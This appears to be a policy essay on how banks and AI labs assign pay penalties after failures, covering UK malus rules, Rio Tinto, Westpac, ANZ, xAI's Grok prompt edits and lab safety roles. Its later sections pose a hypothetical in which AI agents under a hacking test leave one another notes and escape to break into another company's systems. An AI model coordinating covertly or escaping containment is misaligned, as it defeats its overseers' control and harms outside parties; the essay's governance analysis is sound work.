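| Person | Conduct | Ground for the penalty | Cut to bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader | Entered the false trades | Direct involvement | 100% |
| Head of trading | Never checked whether anyone followed up alerts | Indirect responsibility through seniority | 60% |
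| Colleague at the next desk | Saw entries that made no sense and told nobody | Failure to act on what they should have known | 40% |
| Head of trading risk | Let the team leave alerts about the trader unread for a month | Failure within a control function | 30% |

The head of trading loses a larger share than the colleague, despite being further from the false trades, because checking on traders was a central part of the head's job. Another committee could reasonably take the larger share from the colleague. The PRA lets banks consider both culpability and proximity to the incident, and does not say which should count for more.

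The head of trading risk works in a control function, a team that checks other people's work. The FCA expects people in control functions to answer for weaknesses in those functions, but it places primary responsibility on the business that took the risk. If risk staff lost as much as traders whenever a trader broke the rules, traders might see compliance as the risk department's job. The PRA Rulebook also requires banks to base control staff's pay on the staff's own objectives, not on the performance of the business they check. The head of trading risk can therefore lose pay over the unread alerts, but shouldn't lose it merely because the trading desk had a bad year.

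### Senior managers who kept their bonuses

In 80% of the risk events that led banks to apply malus to staff, no senior manager lost any pay, according to PRA staff analysis published in November 2024. The PRA had already told banks that penalties should not stop at the people directly to blame, but it found little evidence that banks consistently applied them further up the management chain.

It would be surprising if oversight had been adequate in four out of five failures serious enough for a bank to cancel somebody's deferred pay. But senior managers may not have escaped unfairly in every one of those cases, because a junior employee sometimes gets round sound controls even when the executive in charge has taken every reasonable step.

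Part of the explanation may be how banks set executives' bonuses. The PRA's 2020 evaluation of the Senior Managers Regime found that banks usually included a manager's formal responsibilities in a broader scorecard, without linking them directly to pay. If managing risk counts for 20% of a scorecard, an executive who scores zero on it and full marks on everything else still gets 80% of the bonus. The trader at the bottom of the chain, whose conduct goes to a disciplinary hearing, has no other scores to limit the loss.

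The PRA responded with rule 11.4A, which came into force on 16 October 2025. Under the rule, a bank must:

1. set specific criteria for adjusting pay because of a risk, either before or after it causes harm
2. make sure the criteria cover situations where it is reasonable to hold someone responsible because of their role or seniority
3. consider an adjustment whenever the criteria are met.

The rule covers "material risk takers", the staff whose work can materially affect the bank's risks, including all senior management. The bank must consider a cut but doesn't have to make one. A committee could briefly discuss an executive's part in a failure and leave the bonus unchanged. But it would have to apply criteria the bank had already written down, which makes it harder to overlook the executive.

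It is too early to tell whether the rule has changed who pays. The rule applies only to performance years that began after it came into force. For a bank whose year runs from January to December, the first such year is 2026, and committees will normally decide those bonuses in early 2027.

Three respondents to the PRA's consultation asked for a clearer definition of "reasonable". Two asked what to do when the link between a manager and a bad outcome was unclear, for instance because markets or world events had contributed. In its final policy, the PRA refused to set a threshold or add guidance, because banks' businesses vary so much and it did not want to restrict their discretion. It referred banks to its existing explanation of reasonable steps and let them decide how serious an incident must be before they assess who was accountable.

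There is a good case for the PRA's refusal to set a threshold. If it had set one at, say, a £10 million loss, banks would have had a reason to argue that a failure had cost £9.9 million, and a dangerous near miss would not have counted. But without a threshold, a bank can write penalty criteria that its executives will rarely meet. Two managers who made the same mistake at different banks could also be penalised very differently, with no common standard to point to.

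### Rio Tinto's three executives and Westpac's 38 staff

Two Australian cases from 2020 show how differently boards can distribute individual penalties when no single person caused the failure.

On 24 May 2020 the mining company Rio Tinto blew up rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia to extend an iron ore mine. People had used the shelters as far back as 46,000 years ago. The state government had consented in 2013, but the destruction devastated the traditional owners, the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura people. Rio Tinto's board published a review that August. It found no single root cause and described a series of decisions, actions and omissions over many years.

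The board nevertheless penalised three people. The chief executive, Jean-Sébastien Jacques, lost his annual bonus and £1 million of a long-term share award, about £2.7 million in all. Chris Salisbury, who ran the iron ore business, and Simone Niven, who was in charge of community relations, lost their annual bonuses. The board considered the three only partly responsible, and for things they had failed to do.

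None of the three had held those jobs in 2013, when the company obtained consent for a mine plan that would destroy the shelters. Their responsibility came from the years afterwards, when there was still time to change the plan. Archaeologists had excavated the site in 2014 and told the company that it was exceptionally important. In the FCA's terms, the executives had "failed to prevent" the harm. The people who chose the plan may have been more to blame, but a company has little control over the pay of executives who left years ago.

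Many investors and Aboriginal groups thought the penalties were far too light. On 11 September, less than three weeks after the review, Rio Tinto announced that all three executives would leave. Pressure on the board had grown in that time, though the facts had changed little. Jacques's reported pay for 2020 still rose to about £7.2 million because earlier share awards had done well. At the 2021 annual meetings, most of the votes cast were against the company's pay report.

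Westpac, one of Australia's largest banks, spread its penalties much more widely. In November 2019 the country's financial intelligence agency accused it of breaking money-laundering law more than 23 million times, mostly by failing to report international transfers on time. In June 2020 the bank announced that its own review had found that parts of the bank had not understood the risk, that it had too few experts, and that nobody had clear responsibility for the whole process. The bank described these as faults of omission and found no intentional wrongdoing.

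Westpac cut the pay of 38 people by a total of about A$13 million, whereas often nobody loses pay when responsibility is unclear. The cuts ranged from part of a bonus to all of it. The average was about A$340,000, so sharing the penalties among many people did not make them trivial. The total was still only about 1% of the A$1.3 billion in penalties that Westpac later agreed to pay the government.

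Penalising 38 people fits a failure with many contributors better than penalising three, and makes it less likely that one person will carry the blame for everyone. But outsiders can't judge whether Westpac graded its staff fairly without knowing what each person did. Rio Tinto named its three executives, so its shareholders could at least argue about whether the penalties were right.

### ANZ and its former chief executive

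ANZ, another of Australia's big banks, imposed much larger cuts in 2025, and its former chief executive sued. In September 2025 the bank admitted misconduct in several cases brought by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC). According to East & Partners' *Former ANZ chief Shayne Elliott drops legal action against bank*, ANZ had acted unconscionably in a government bond deal, misreported trading data and mistreated nearly 65,000 customers. The regulator and the bank proposed A$240 million in penalties, but the court set them at A$250 million that December (ASIC, *Federal Court orders $250 million combined penalties against ANZ*, 2025).

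In 2024, after regulators had raised concerns, ANZ gave its chief executive, Shayne Elliott, 52% of his maximum short-term bonus. Outside reviews were still under way, and the board decided on the information it had. That December, at least 25% of shareholder votes went against ANZ's pay report, which counted as a first "strike" under Australian law. A second strike the next year triggers a vote on whether to remove the directors.

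Elliott stepped down in May 2025. According to ANZ's annual report (ANZ, 2025), the board considered how accountable each executive was once the reviews were complete, and looked at the combined effect of its 2024 and 2025 decisions. The board gave Elliott no short-term bonus for 2025. The other senior executives received an average of 10% of their maximum, compared with 60% the year before.

The board cut the group's pay and cut that of its former leader, Elliott, more heavily. According to ANZ, no Australian-based member of the executive team received a short-term bonus, except those in acting roles. A uniform zero is hard to reconcile with careful individual grading, unless each executive who missed out deserved to lose the whole bonus. The board then cut to zero some of the long-term awards Elliott was due to receive in 2025 and 2026.

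Most of the money came from the top of the bank, as ANZ's *CPS 511 Remuneration Disclosure* (2025) shows.

| Group at ANZ | People in the group | Total pay cuts for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, old and new | 2 | A$13.26 million |
| Other senior managers | 14 | A$13.88 million |
| Highly paid material risk takers | 19 | A$0.11 million |
| Other material risk takers | 21 | A$0.89 million |

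The 16 people in the top two rows took 96% of the cuts, losing an average of A$1.7 million each. The other 40 lost an average of A$25,000. The PRA found nearly the reverse at British banks, but it counted how often senior managers lost pay, while ANZ's table totals the amounts lost, and executives have much more pay to lose. The table also leaves out ordinary employees.

Elliott sued ANZ in the Supreme Court of New South Wales in December 2025. Press reports put his loss at A$13.5 million. He said he accepted the need for accountability and had offered to give up part of his bonus, according to MPA's *Elliott sues ANZ over lost bonuses as pay fight heats up*. But he argued that the bank had agreed the terms of his departure and then broken the contract, so his public complaint was more about whether ANZ still had the right to impose a penalty than about whether he deserved one.

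The same month, nearly a third of shareholder votes went against the pay report, which gave ANZ its second strike. Nearly 98% then voted to keep the directors. In The Nightly's *ANZ receives second strike against remuneration report*, the chairman, Paul O'Sullivan, said that many of those who voted against the report thought the board hadn't gone far enough, while the bank was in court over the cuts it had made.

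Elliott dropped the case on 24 February 2026. ANZ's *Update on former CEO's legal action* confirms that the bank paid him nothing and made him no commitments, and that each side bore its own costs. The case appears to have ended there, without a judgment, so it set no precedent on how far an exit agreement limits a board's power to cancel unvested awards. A company that agrees an executive's departure while an investigation is open would be wise to reserve that power in writing.

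### Grok and the employee who changed the prompt

At AI labs, the best-known attempts to blame an individual have been public statements, with no known pay penalty. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found a line in its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) directing it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's head of engineering, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture.

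On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI said this happened because somebody had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation, circumventing its review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, monitor its answers around the clock and add checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review.

Both explanations may be true, but neither is complete. If one employee could change the instructions of a chatbot with millions of users without a colleague's approval, somebody had designed or tolerated a system that allowed it. The promise of new checks in May implies that employees could still bypass the old ones three months after the first incident. Under the FCA's grading, a committee would look first at the person who made the edit, then at anyone who saw it and kept quiet, and then at whoever was responsible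 for controlling changes to the prompt.

The case against management was also stronger the second time. In February, an executive could have said that nobody expected an employee to do this. By May the company had had a warning, and the PRA expects managers to take more care after one. The employee's fault may also have been greater in May, since getting round a review is worse than not asking for one. xAI does not appear to have named either employee or said whether anyone lost pay, so outsiders cannot tell how it divided the responsibility.

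When Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, xAI blamed a software update that had reactivated old instructions for 16 hours, and did not single out an employee. This explanation avoids scapegoating, but it leaves unclear who approved the update and who wrote the instructions.

### Scapegoats

Scapegoating means punishing someone for more than their share of a failure because it suits other people. Whoever controls the investigation has the best opportunity to do it. At ANZ, the chief executive chairs a group that reviews accountability for staff below the executive team. The heads of risk, finance and human resources also sit on it. Any of these four might have set the budget or deadline that led an employee to cut corners.

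ANZ has some protection against this. The chief risk officer must approve who leads each review and what it covers, or the chief executive must if the event involves the risk department. The board, not the group, decides on penalties for executives and approves cuts to the deferred pay of other material risk takers. But the scope of a review can matter more than the honesty of the person leading it, because a reviewer assigned to find out who changed a prompt may never ask why one person was able to change it.

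Senior people can be scapegoats as well. Rio Tinto's board first judged that its three executives deserved to lose some pay, then parted with them after investors and the public objected. They may have deserved to go, but a penalty that depends on how angry outsiders are no longer depends only on what the person did. A board under threat also has an interest in blaming someone else.

Defenders of individual penalties acknowledge the danger but think the alternative is worse. If a company never names anyone, the people who made the worst decisions lose as much pay as everyone else, or none. A grading system also gives junior employees some protection, because it requires the committee to look beyond the first person it finds. The regulators expect banks to let people under investigation give their side and to involve audit, legal and risk staff. If xAI had published a root-cause analysis and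 an accountability review after the February incident, readers could have judged whether the employee was the main problem.

These answers depend on the company following its own procedure. The PRA's 80% figure suggests that banks often didn't, since they already had guidance telling them to look further up the management chain. Rule 11.4A should make that omission easier to spot, but a committee determined to protect an executive can still record a reason for doing so.

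### Judging with hindsight

Once people know that something went wrong, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this effect on legal judgements in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They gave people evidence about the risk of a flood and a precaution that a city could pay for. Among those deciding beforehand, 24% thought the risk was high enough to justify the precaution. Among those who learned that the flood had happened, 57% thought the city had been negligent not to take it.

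Hindsight is a particular problem for the FCA's category of people who "could have been reasonably expected" to know. After a disaster, a committee reads one strange log entry and wonders how anyone could have missed it, but the employee saw it among hundreds of others, most of which meant nothing. The size of the pay cut also depends on the failure's impact, so two risk officers who ignore identical alerts can receive very different penalties.

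A company can reduce the bias by judging people on the records they had at the time. It could also give a reviewer several similar decisions with the outcomes removed and ask which were careless. If the reviewer can't pick out the one that led to disaster, the case for a heavy penalty is weak. This would be cumbersome for every small lapse, but reasonable before cancelling a person's entire bonus.

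Defenders can also point out that concerns about hindsight bias don't excuse everyone. Rio Tinto had the archaeologists' findings years before the blast. In the earlier example, the colleague who saw trades that made no sense could have asked about them without foreseeing customers' losses. Hindsight bias is much less likely to distort a penalty for ignoring a clear warning than one for missing a faint one.

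### Accountability without culpability

A person can be accountable for a failure without being culpable. ANZ's annual report defines accountability in this broad sense. The bank's executives are "ultimately responsible" for managing risk and for the bank's performance, so they should bear consequences when things go wrong. Under that definition, the board can impose consequences without finding that an executive made a mistake.

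The clearest example is Nuno Matos, who succeeded Elliott in May 2025. AAP's *Fines and staff redundancies hurt ANZ's bottom line* reports that Matos went without a short-term bonus for the year, although the failures happened before he arrived. He suggested this himself, and the chairman praised him for leading by example. Nobody thought Matos was to blame. Forcing the same loss on him would have been unfair and could not have made anyone more careful about decisions already taken.

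The UK regulators are not entirely clear about whether a senior person must be at fault. The FCA's guidance covers people who are indirectly responsible "by virtue of their role or seniority", without mentioning any lapse. The PRA's examples of suitable criteria include managers who "failed to take adequate steps" to ensure that their teams managed risk properly. An executive who had done everything reasonable could therefore have their pay cut at a bank that followed the FCA's wording, but not at one that adopted the PRA's example.

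Supporters of the stricter approach argue that large executive salaries are partly payment for accepting this risk, and that people who share in the profits should share in the losses. But an executive who will lose the same amount after a failure, however carefully they supervised, has less reason to supervise carefully, except to make a failure less likely. The public will also usually see a large cut as a sign of guilt, however the company defines it in its annual report.

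A committee could deal with this by setting two penalties. An executive might lose 20% of their bonus after any serious failure in their area, under a rule they accepted when they took the job. They might lose up to the other 80% if an investigation found that they had neglected that area. The company would announce the two penalties separately. Executives would still have a strong reason to take every reasonable step, and those who did would lose some money after a failure but not their reputation.

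Grading penalties by culpability creates a problem when people speak up late. The FCA expects staff to act "promptly". An employee who noticed a problem in May, hoped it would go away and reports it in July is also revealing their own two-month delay. If the committee penalises that delay in full, the next employee who has waited will probably keep quiet. The committee could instead reduce the penalty for anyone who comes forward before the failure is discovered, and reserve the heaviest cuts for people who waited until investigators found them. Someone who reported in July would then be penalised more than someone who reported in May, but less than someone who never reported.

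## How would each penalty work at a frontier AI lab?

When a UK bank penalises someone after a failure, it already has written responsibilities and deferred pay in place, and its regulator expects it to link the two. Frontier AI labs have some named safety roles and a lot of unvested stock, but the main laws on frontier AI don't require labs to tie anyone's stock to how well that person does a safety job.

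### Roles that labs have already created

The closest equivalent at a lab to a senior manager's statement of responsibilities is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which covers severe risks from its models. The policy provides for a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, makes sure the policy gets enough resources, reviews major contracts, and receives reports that the company may have broken the policy. The post has existed since the policy's first version, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

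Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models. The officer and the chief executive together decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may do next. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. The Trust is a group of trustees who have no financial interest in Anthropic and elect most of its directors.

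After a bad release, a pay committee at Anthropic would therefore know whom to question first. It would have less guidance after a failure like OpenAI's in July 2026, where much depended on whether on-call staff could halt a single test, because the policy assigns decisions about models, not individual test runs. The published procedure also has no tie-break if the officer and the chief executive disagree. In addition, the officer receives complaints about decisions that he or she may have approved. Anthropic reduces that conflict of interest by letting staff report to an executive who doesn't work under the officer, and by including a board member among the recipients of complaints about the officer. When a report turns out to be true, Anthropic promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action", without specifying whether that includes pay.

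Other labs have relied more on committees. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends what to do about a dangerous model, and the company's leadership decides. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of the same year sends such questions to internal councils. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 takes a more individual approach and provides for an "owner" for each major risk. An owner who can act on what they find is easier to hold responsible than a group that only gives advice.

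### Laws that stop at the company

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) divides responsibility more fully. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to assigning oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance of the most serious risks to particular parts of the organisation, from the board to operational teams. They also commit to incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. Each company can choose its own incentives, which could include a pay penalty.

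California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, penalise companies, and neither sets a fine for a manager who failed to prevent a violation. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, such as a failure to follow its own published safety framework. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is less than Anthropic spends on an average employee in a year. GovAI notes that labs' own frameworks served as a foundation for both acts and for the EU's AI Act, so labs may have some influence over later laws. If a lab started naming an owner for each decision, legislators could copy the practice.

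In late September 2026, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord on superintelligence. One of its four commitments was to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026), which argues that under voluntary arrangements like this, a company shares only what it wants to.

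One US rule does apply to executives' pay, but only when a company listed on a stock exchange has to correct its accounts. The company must then recover any pay based on financial results that its executives would not have received on the correct figures, even if they did nothing wrong. Anthropic came under this rule when it joined the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026. But an AI agent's break-in doesn't make a company's accounts wrong, and Dario and Daniela Amodei's stock units don't depend on Anthropic's profits.

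A lab could add the term that malus requires to its equity and severance plans. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists both kinds of plan among the contracts that Anthropic filed for its share offering. It also reports that employees lose a special class of voting stock if they go to work for a competitor, so Anthropic has at least shown that it can attach conditions to stock. These employees lose no money, however, because the stock has no economic rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

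### Proposals to name an officer

In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes a federal law requiring every large AI developer to name an officer responsible for maintaining and carrying out its safety framework. The law would cover only companies that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have begun training a model using at least 10²⁶ calculations. Penalties for breaking the law would fall on the developer, so the regulator could question the officer, but the officer would not have the personal liability that UK senior managers have. ARI also wants a permanent team of government examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest US banks. Naming an officer could still be useful because the examiners would know whom to ask about a missing control before it caused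 harm.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, focuses on decisions to pause a release. He wants boards to specify who can pause one, what evidence triggers a pause, what must change before work resumes and who can override a pause. Anyone who overrides a pause would have to record the reasons before the release. Sharma also suggests the finance chief work out how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customers and staff pay. He calls for "clear consequences" for managers who bypass a safeguard, but doesn't specify a penalty.

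The main objection to a single safety officer is that everyone else may come to treat safety as that person's job. UK financial regulators faced a similar choice when they considered making AI a separate senior manager responsibility. Most responses opposed the idea, according to *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability* (Noon, 2026). The regulators instead confirmed that whoever is responsible for an area of the business, such as retail lending, is also responsible for the AI used in it.

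At a lab, this approach would make the head of research responsible for training and the head of infrastructure responsible for containing models. It would work less well for decisions that involve several departments. In July 2026, the decision to stop a test involved evaluation, security and research, so a lab that only made each head responsible for their own department could still have had no one responsible for that decision.

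A second objection is that an officer who can't delay a launch would take the blame for other people's decisions. Anthropic's officer approves decisions, but shares the final one with a chief executive who must also satisfy customers and investors. A third objection is the burden on small companies, which helped persuade the UK Treasury to drop the reversed burden of proof. ARI's thresholds largely avoid that problem, because only a handful of companies would meet them.

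### One failure and three penalties

Imagine a lab with 250 researchers, 100 safety evaluators, 200 infrastructure and security engineers, and 50 policy staff. Each of these 600 people receives a $400,000 salary, a $100,000 bonus and $1 million of stock that will vest over the next year. Each of the four groups also has a head, who receives a $1 million salary, a $1 million bonus and $9 million of stock vesting over the same period. The bonus pool is therefore $64 million. The terms of every stock award allow the lab to cancel unvested stock after a safety failure.

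In May the evaluators start testing a model's hacking ability without the monitoring software that the lab uses elsewhere. The evaluators and the engineers each think the other group decided this was safe. In early June a researcher sees AI agents leaving one another notes on an internal server and tells nobody. Later that month, an alert wakes the on-call engineer, who finds the notes and looks for a rule on when to stop a test. There isn't one, because the policy staff put off writing it so they could finish the documents for a release. The engineer asks the evaluators, who discuss it but don't reach a decision, and the test continues.

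In July the server crashes. The engineers repair it, and somebody restarts the test the next day, but no record shows who approved the restart. A week later the agents break into another company's systems.

| Design | Who pays | How much | What the committee must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% cut to the bonus pool | All 604 people | $20,000 for each employee and $200,000 for each head, $12.8 million in total | A serious failure happened, and it arose inside the lab |
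| Senior manager's duty | The head of evaluation | $2 million, a fifth of the head's bonus and vesting stock | Test runs were the head's written responsibility, and the head did not take reasonable steps to keep them safe |
| Penalty for personal fault | The researcher who saw the notes | $60,000 | What the researcher saw, and that a careful colleague would have reported it |

The committee collects so little for personal fault because most of the lapses have no clear culprit. The engineer raised the alarm and looked for a rule, and the policy staff had a deadline. A group of evaluators let the test continue, but none of them made the decision, and nobody knows who approved the restart. That leaves only a researcher who had no power over the test.

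The head of evaluation has to pay more because the lab had made that person responsible for test runs before May. Even if the committee doesn't know who restarted the test, it can ask why the head had no procedure for approving a restart and why hard tests began without monitors. If the lab had never written the responsibility down, the head could say, perhaps truthfully, that containment was the engineers' job.

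Each design would also change what people do before a failure. No lab is known to have tried any of the three designs, so the predictions in this table are based on the incentives and on the experiments on shared responsibility.

| Function | 20% pool cut | Senior manager's duty | Penalty for personal fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Staff mention odd results slightly more often | The head of evaluation asks researchers what they have noticed | Staff report every oddity, or avoid looking at logs that aren't theirs |
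| Evaluation | Little change | The head insists on monitors and a stop procedure before hard tests begin | Staff get written approval for each test and prefer easier ones |
| Infrastructure and security | Little change | Engineers have to show that the test environment is secure | On-call staff pass every alert to somebody else |
| Policy | Little change | Staff write the stop rule first, because the head of evaluation needs it | Staff write long rules that protect whoever wrote them |

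### Looking, speaking and stopping

Three gaps allowed the test to go wrong: nobody was watching what the agents did, the person who saw the notes said nothing, and nobody had clear authority to stop the test.

A pool cut does little to make anyone check that the monitors are running. Each of the 604 people would lose money if the agents escaped, but checking whether another team had switched on its software would still seem like somebody else's task. A penalty for personal fault works well when the lab has given a task to one person and can verify from a log that it was done. It fails here because the lab never gave anyone the task of checking the monitors. The head of evaluation is the only person with both a strong reason to ask about the monitors and the power to delay the test until they are running.

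The researcher's silence is harder to fix. After two weeks of not reporting the notes, the researcher has a reason to keep hiding the delay, because admitting it would bring a penalty. Once harm has occurred, a pool cut also gives colleagues a reason to keep quiet. The head of evaluation benefits from hearing bad news early, though some heads will make it clear that they don't want to hear it.

Under ARI's proposal, a developer would never face a penalty merely for a truthful disclosure, or for filing errors that it corrected itself in good faith. A lab could extend similar protection to its staff by promising that a report will never be the only ground for a pay cut, although the conduct it describes could still be.

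Rewarding people for speaking up doesn't help if managers ignore them, as OpenAI executives reportedly did with the two employees who warned about monitoring. The penalty should then fall on whoever received the warning, so the lab needs a record of the warning and the reply. Anthropic updates its board every quarter on reports that it may have broken its scaling policy, including those it couldn't substantiate, so directors can see what managers dismissed.

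A penalty can't give someone authority they don't have. If the lab had threatened the on-call engineer with a $60,000 loss, the engineer would still have been unable to overrule the evaluators, and might have sent more emails to prove that the decision was someone else's. A pool cut has the same weakness. A senior manager's duty is better because the head can give on-call staff the right to pause a test, and would struggle to show that they took reasonable steps if they hadn't. The head also has to be reachable, or have a deputy who can decide, because alerts can come at any hour.

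People also need to be safe from blame when they pause something that turns out to be harmless. If nine pauses in ten are false alarms, an engineer who expects complaints about each one will soon stop pausing. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule deals with this by making a pause the expected response to the most severe alerts.

### A combined design

A lab could use parts of all three designs. Suppose it adopts these rules:

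- After a serious failure, everyone loses 5% of their bonus, which is $5,000 for an employee and $50,000 for a head.
- Every test, training run and release has a named owner who decides whether to stop it and whether to restart it. On-call staff can pause it without asking. An owner who fails to take reasonable steps loses a fifth of their bonus and vesting stock, or half if they ignored a clear warning.
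- Other staff lose $300,000 if the committee proves that they were careless, and half that if they come forward before the investigators find out.

The next table applies these rules to the original failure and three variations. The head of evaluation owns the test in each case.

| What happens | Pool cut | Owner | Other staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events unfold as before | $3.2 million | $2 million | $300,000 from the researcher, or $150,000 if they come forward |
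| The on-call engineer pauses the test, and the owner restarts it without asking what caused the alert | $3.2 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| Everyone takes proper care, but the agents escape through a flaw that nobody knew about | $3.2 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| The researcher reports the notes at once, and the owner stops the test before any harm | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

It makes sense that the owner's penalty is heaviest when the owner had a warning and the power to act on it, and zero when the owner did everything reasonable. The engineer who paused the test loses only the $5,000 that everyone loses.

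The pool cut is the weakest part. It is the same size whether the lab was reckless or unlucky, and too small to make anyone more careful. For the engineer in the earlier example, a $5,000 cut would make the extra check worth only $100.

The lab could make a small cut more useful by waiving it whenever a staff member reports the failure before an outsider discovers it. Waiving a $5,000 cut would lose hardly any deterrence, while waiving a $20,000 cut would lose some. Someone who reported the failure would then save 600 colleagues $5,000 each, or $3 million in total, instead of costing them that amount. The owner's penalty would still apply, so the person with the most control over the test might still want to keep the failure quiet.

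Whether the owner stops a test depends on the rest of their pay. Suppose the owner is the head of evaluation, and stopping would delay a release and cost them half of a $1 million bonus, but would lower the chance of a serious failure by ten percentage points. With a $2 million penalty for such a failure, stopping would save the head an expected $200,000 in penalties but lose them $500,000 in bonus. To make stopping the better choice financially, the lab would have to raise the penalty above $5 million or, more cheaply, stop paying the head for meeting release dates. Sharma's exercise of modelling a 90-day delay would reveal this conflict before an alert arrived.

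Naming too many owners can also cause problems. A lab that runs hundreds of tests might list a junior evaluator as the owner of each, and then penalise people who never felt able to contradict a head of research. An owner has to be senior enough to refuse the people who want the work to continue, and the head of the function should remain responsible for choosing owners who are.

### Stock, rivals and changing jobs

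The combined design depends on cancelling stock, which, unlike a banker's deferred cash, changes in price. An employee with $1 million of vesting stock who loses $60,000 of it will be no worse off than before if the share price rises by about 6%. The lab can't prevent this, but it can set the penalty as a number of shares and tell the employee what those shares were worth on the day of the decision.

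Even a large penalty may be trivial for founders. According to Gerut, Anthropic gave Dario and Daniela Amodei about 2.9 million stock units each in 2026, and their salaries rose to $1.4 million. At the $83 share price that Anthropic (2026) set for its offering, each founder's units were worth about $244 million. Cancelling 1% of them would cost a founder more than a year's salary. But each founder's whole stake was worth about $19.9 billion, so cancelling all the units would cost them only about 1.2% of their stake. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their stock, so charities would bear most of the loss if the founders keep that promise.

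A board would probably affect a founder more by taking away a power, such as the right to restart a test without a second approval, but it would need to be independent enough to do so. At Anthropic, the founders control 50.1% of the ordinary shareholder vote, but the trust elects a majority of the directors. A pay committee made up of those directors would not depend on the founders for its seats. The company would have to set up such a committee voluntarily, because Nasdaq doesn't require an independent pay committee at a company that one group controls.

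Money may also matter less to some staff than to bankers. Fore reports that Anthropic has increasingly tried to hire people who care more about the work than the pay. Such people might take a written finding of carelessness more seriously than losing $60,000, and resent it more if they thought it unfair.

Employees can escape malus by resigning, but a researcher who did so to avoid a $300,000 cut would normally lose all their unvested stock, unless a rival replaced it. Malus makes replacing the stock cheaper for the rival, because the researcher has less of it left. California, where several leading labs have their headquarters, also voids most agreements that prevent employees from joining a competitor.

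UK banks must tell a new employer about a person's past breaches of the conduct rules. AI labs have no equivalent requirement, so a researcher who hid a failure at one lab could be running tests at another a month later. A shared system of references would make this harder, but a lab could also use it to harm someone who had criticised the lab. References would be safer if they contained only findings that the employee had been able to appeal to someone outside the company.

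Jobs at labs change quickly too. A head of evaluation might take over a product team in August, before the investigation of a July failure ends. If the lab keeps only a current list of responsibilities, it may question the wrong person. Recording who owned each test and release, and when, works better than relying on job titles. When an owner moves, a short handover note should list unresolved alerts, so that the old owner can't escape responsibility for a warning by moving and the new owner can't be blamed for one they never received.

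### Safety staff and what they find

Under a UK principle, a business should bear more of a penalty than the people who check it. That principle does not work for a failure like the one in July 2026, because the dangerous activity was itself a safety test. In the imaginary lab, the head of evaluation has the duty, while the product teams that wanted the model lose pay only through the pool cut.

The head could respond by making tests safer or easier. Easier tests would reduce the chance of a penalty, but the lab would learn less about what its models can do. The committee therefore has to penalise unsafe testing without penalising difficult testing or unwelcome results. One way is to agree on the safeguards for a test before it begins and judge the head only on whether they were adequate and in place. The committee should also examine the conduct of anyone who pressed for the test to finish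 quickly.

A company can also present a reprisal as a penalty for carelessness. Outsiders find it hard to tell the difference, as the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling information shows. Koch et al., who support whistleblowers, give the researchers' side. Jasmine Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident, because of an IT error, and reported it within minutes. Mikita Balesni said he was told that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI has not published evidence that would settle the dispute.

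OpenAI had a legitimate reason to act if its account is right, but if Wang's is right, other staff may conclude that reporting their own mistakes is dangerous. A lab with pay penalties would face the same doubts more often, since cutting someone's stock is easier than dismissing them and attracts less attention. SB 53 offers some protection by forbidding large developers to retaliate when employees who manage the most serious risks report a danger, so a pay cut soon after such a report could end in court.

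The lab could also take these decisions away from the managers whom safety staff criticise. It could require directors to approve any penalty on an evaluator, after an outside reviewer has compared it with the pay that product staff lost for similar lapses. If an engineer on a product team kept a full bonus after sending the same kind of document to the wrong person, the evaluator's penalty would be hard to justify.

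### Work done by AI agents

AI agents now do some work that a pay committee would once have traced to a person. An agent might review the logs, miss the notes on the server and report that everything is normal. It has no pay to cut, so the prospect of a penalty can't make it more careful. Staff may also relax because they assume the agent is watching, much as they would with a competent colleague.

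Penalising whoever supervises an AI agent is fair only if that person could have noticed the agent's mistake. ARI lists conditions for meaningful human oversight of automated AI research that a committee could adapt. Supervisors must be able to intervene before the agents' work goes any further, have enough information and resources to check that it is safe, and receive it slowly enough to assess each action properly.

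If a lab asks one evaluator to approve 400 agent actions an hour, the evaluator has nine seconds for each and will approve nearly all of them without understanding them. Cutting the evaluator's pay for missing a dangerous action would achieve little. It would be more useful to ask who decided that one person could supervise so many agents, and whether that manager had evidence that it would work. ARI would have labs report the share of agents' output that a person examines, and the committee could start from that figure.

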